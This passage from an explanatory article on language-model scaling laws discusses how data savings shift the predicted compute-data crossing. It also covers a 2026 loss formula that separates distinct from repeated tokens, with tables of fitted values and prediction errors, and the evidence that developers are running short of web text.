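This gives a C* of about 6 × 10^6 PF-days, more than 500 times the original 1.1 × 10^4 and about 14 times the compute of Llama 3.1. The next table repeats the calculation for the two savings that didn't need extrapolated asymptotes.

| Assumed data saving | C* (PF-days) | N* (parameters) | D* (tokens) | L* (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 × 10^4 | 1.2 × 10^12 | 2.5 × 10^11 | 1.67 |
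| 2.09 | 2.0 × 10^5 | 9.6 × 10^12 | 5.4 × 10^11 | 1.44 |
| 3.75 | 1.9 × 10^6 | 5.1 × 10^13 | 1.0 × 10^12 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 6.0 × 10^6 | 1.1 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.22 |

A constant saving delays the crossing but can't prevent it, because it lowers the data-limited line without changing its slope. To prevent the crossing, the saving would have to grow almost in proportion to the amount of text, about ninefold for every tenfold increase in D.

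Some evidence suggests that the saving stays constant. Kim and colleagues fitted a data law to each of their recipes, and the exponents were all between 0.23 and 0.24 and the irreducible losses between 1.89 and 1.96 nats. If the exponent and irreducible loss are in fact the same for every recipe, the saving is the same for any amount of text. But each law has three constants fitted to only four data points, and the crossing in the last row is at more than 800 times the largest amount of text in those points.

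The result is very sensitive to this assumption. Suppose the saving were fivefold at 200 million tokens but had disappeared by 20 billion. A power law through the losses at those two sizes would have an exponent of 0.062 instead of 0.095, and extending it would put the crossing at about 900 PF-days, earlier than the original prediction. Better training can therefore move the predicted crossing in either direction, depending on whether it helps as much with large datasets as with small ones.

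The example also exaggerates the gain in loss at large scales, because the 2020 law has no term for irreducible loss. In that law, five times the data lowers the loss by 14% at every dataset size. Kim and colleagues saw a 15% drop at 200 million tokens, but their fitted laws imply a drop of less than 4% at a trillion tokens, where most of the remaining loss is irreducible.

Finally, the saving is relative to their standard recipe, which uses a weight decay of 0.1, not the 2020 recipe, which uses dropout. Comparing the losses wouldn't show which recipe was better, because the 2020 law's 3.28 nats at 200 million tokens is for different text and a different tokenizer. If dropout had already provided part of the gain, the 2020 curve could fall less than the example assumes.

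### Separating distinct tokens from total tokens

In 2026, Bryant and Hao Liu proposed a replacement for the 2022 loss formula that counts distinct tokens and total tokens separately:

L = E + (L_0 − E) × h / (1 + h)

h = a / N^α + b / T^β + c × N^γ / D^δ

T is the number of tokens processed, and L_0 is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability. The first term of h accounts for the model being too small, the second for training being too short, and the third for overfitting, which increases with model size and decreases with the amount of distinct text. When h is very large, the loss approaches L_0. The formula reduces to the 2022 one when h is small, overfitting is negligible, and the model sees each token once. L is the lowest held-out loss during a run, as in the 2020 experiments with early stopping.

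In this formula, one-pass training can't contradict the data limit, because every further pass shrinks the second term without affecting the others.

The formula also gives an expression for L(D). If T grows without limit and we choose the best model size for each D, the first and third terms shrink together and

h is proportional to D^(−αδ/(α+γ))

Bryant and Liu fitted the formula to the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues and got α = 0.391, γ = 0.793 and δ = 0.852, which makes this exponent 0.28. That is not far from the 0.23 to 0.24 that Kim and colleagues found for their data laws. The fit also implies that the best model for 100 million distinct tokens has about 130 million parameters, near the low end of the range in the original experiments.

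The same fit gives β = 0.93, so as the amount of text grows, the benefit of further passes shrinks much faster than the data limit. This would favour the one-epoch hypothesis, but the fit's typical error of 13% is too large to show whether the two curves merge.

To test the formula, Bryant and Liu ran four sets of experiments with repeated data. The tasks were recognizing handwritten digits, classifying small photographs, simulating fluid flow and predicting the text of simple children's stories. In the stories experiment, Transformers with up to 29 million parameters trained for as many as 5,000 epochs. They also refitted the formula to five published sets of language-model runs. For each of the nine sets, they held back the runs with the most compute, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the held-back losses. They then repeated the test, holding back the runs with the most distinct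 data instead. Their formula had the lowest median error in 16 of the 18 tests.

The collections that combine language with heavy repetition matter most for L(D). The table gives the typical errors for those two.

| Runs held back | Bryant and Liu's formula | Effective-data formula of 2023 | 2022 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 experiments, most compute | 6.0% | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| 2023 experiments, most distinct text | 4.6% | 6.9% | 10.9% |
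| Children's stories, most compute | 18.3% | 7.9% | 16.7% |
| Children's stories, most distinct text | 5.6% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

The formula failed in two cases, the one in the third row and the one for digits with the most distinct data held back. Even its best errors, of 5 or 6%, are too large to locate a crossing like the one predicted in 2020, because a 6% error in the height of either line moved C* about tenfold.

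Bryant and Liu say that the fitted constants apply to only one architecture, dataset and training recipe. This is especially important for γ. If γ is above zero, a large enough model does worse on a fixed amount of text, however long it trains. Kim and colleagues saw this effect with ordinary weight decay, but not after tuning the weight decay. Their tuned recipe would correspond to a γ near zero, which Bryant and Liu found in their fluid-flow experiments. The formula can describe the data limit of a given recipe, but it can't predict how far a better recipe would lower that limit.

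### Are developers running out of text?

Text is already scarce in many languages. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtered web text in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian is on the order of 100 million tokens, about the scale of the ensemble experiments.

The evidence that the largest developers are short of text is indirect. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues cited a forecast that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024, but this doesn't show whether the forecast was right, because the forecast covered only high-quality English text. In 2026, Chai and Xiong wrote that developers increasingly repeat data, and Bryant and Liu wrote that even leading developers are starting to reuse text as the supply from the web runs out. Neither paper counts the tokens of a particular developer, and the developers of the strongest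 closed models rarely publish such figures.

The growth rates point towards a fixed floor. Kim and colleagues cite 2024 estimates that the stock of web text grows by 3% a year while the compute used for training grows fourfold. Under the 2022 rule, that growth in compute would double the demand for text every year. Repetition can cover the difference for a while. Muennighoff and colleagues suggested doubling the data by adding code and then training for four epochs, which they expected to be about as good as having eight times as much distinct text. That would cover about three years of growth in demand.

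This shortage is different from the one behind the 2020 crossing. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) notes that the classic scaling laws assume the supply of fresh text can grow freely with compute. The model at the 2020 crossing would have been short of text only because of how the 2020 rule divided compute, and developers could fix that by training smaller models on more text. That fix no longer works when the text runs out, and progress on the same kind of text then depends on how far better training can lower L(D).
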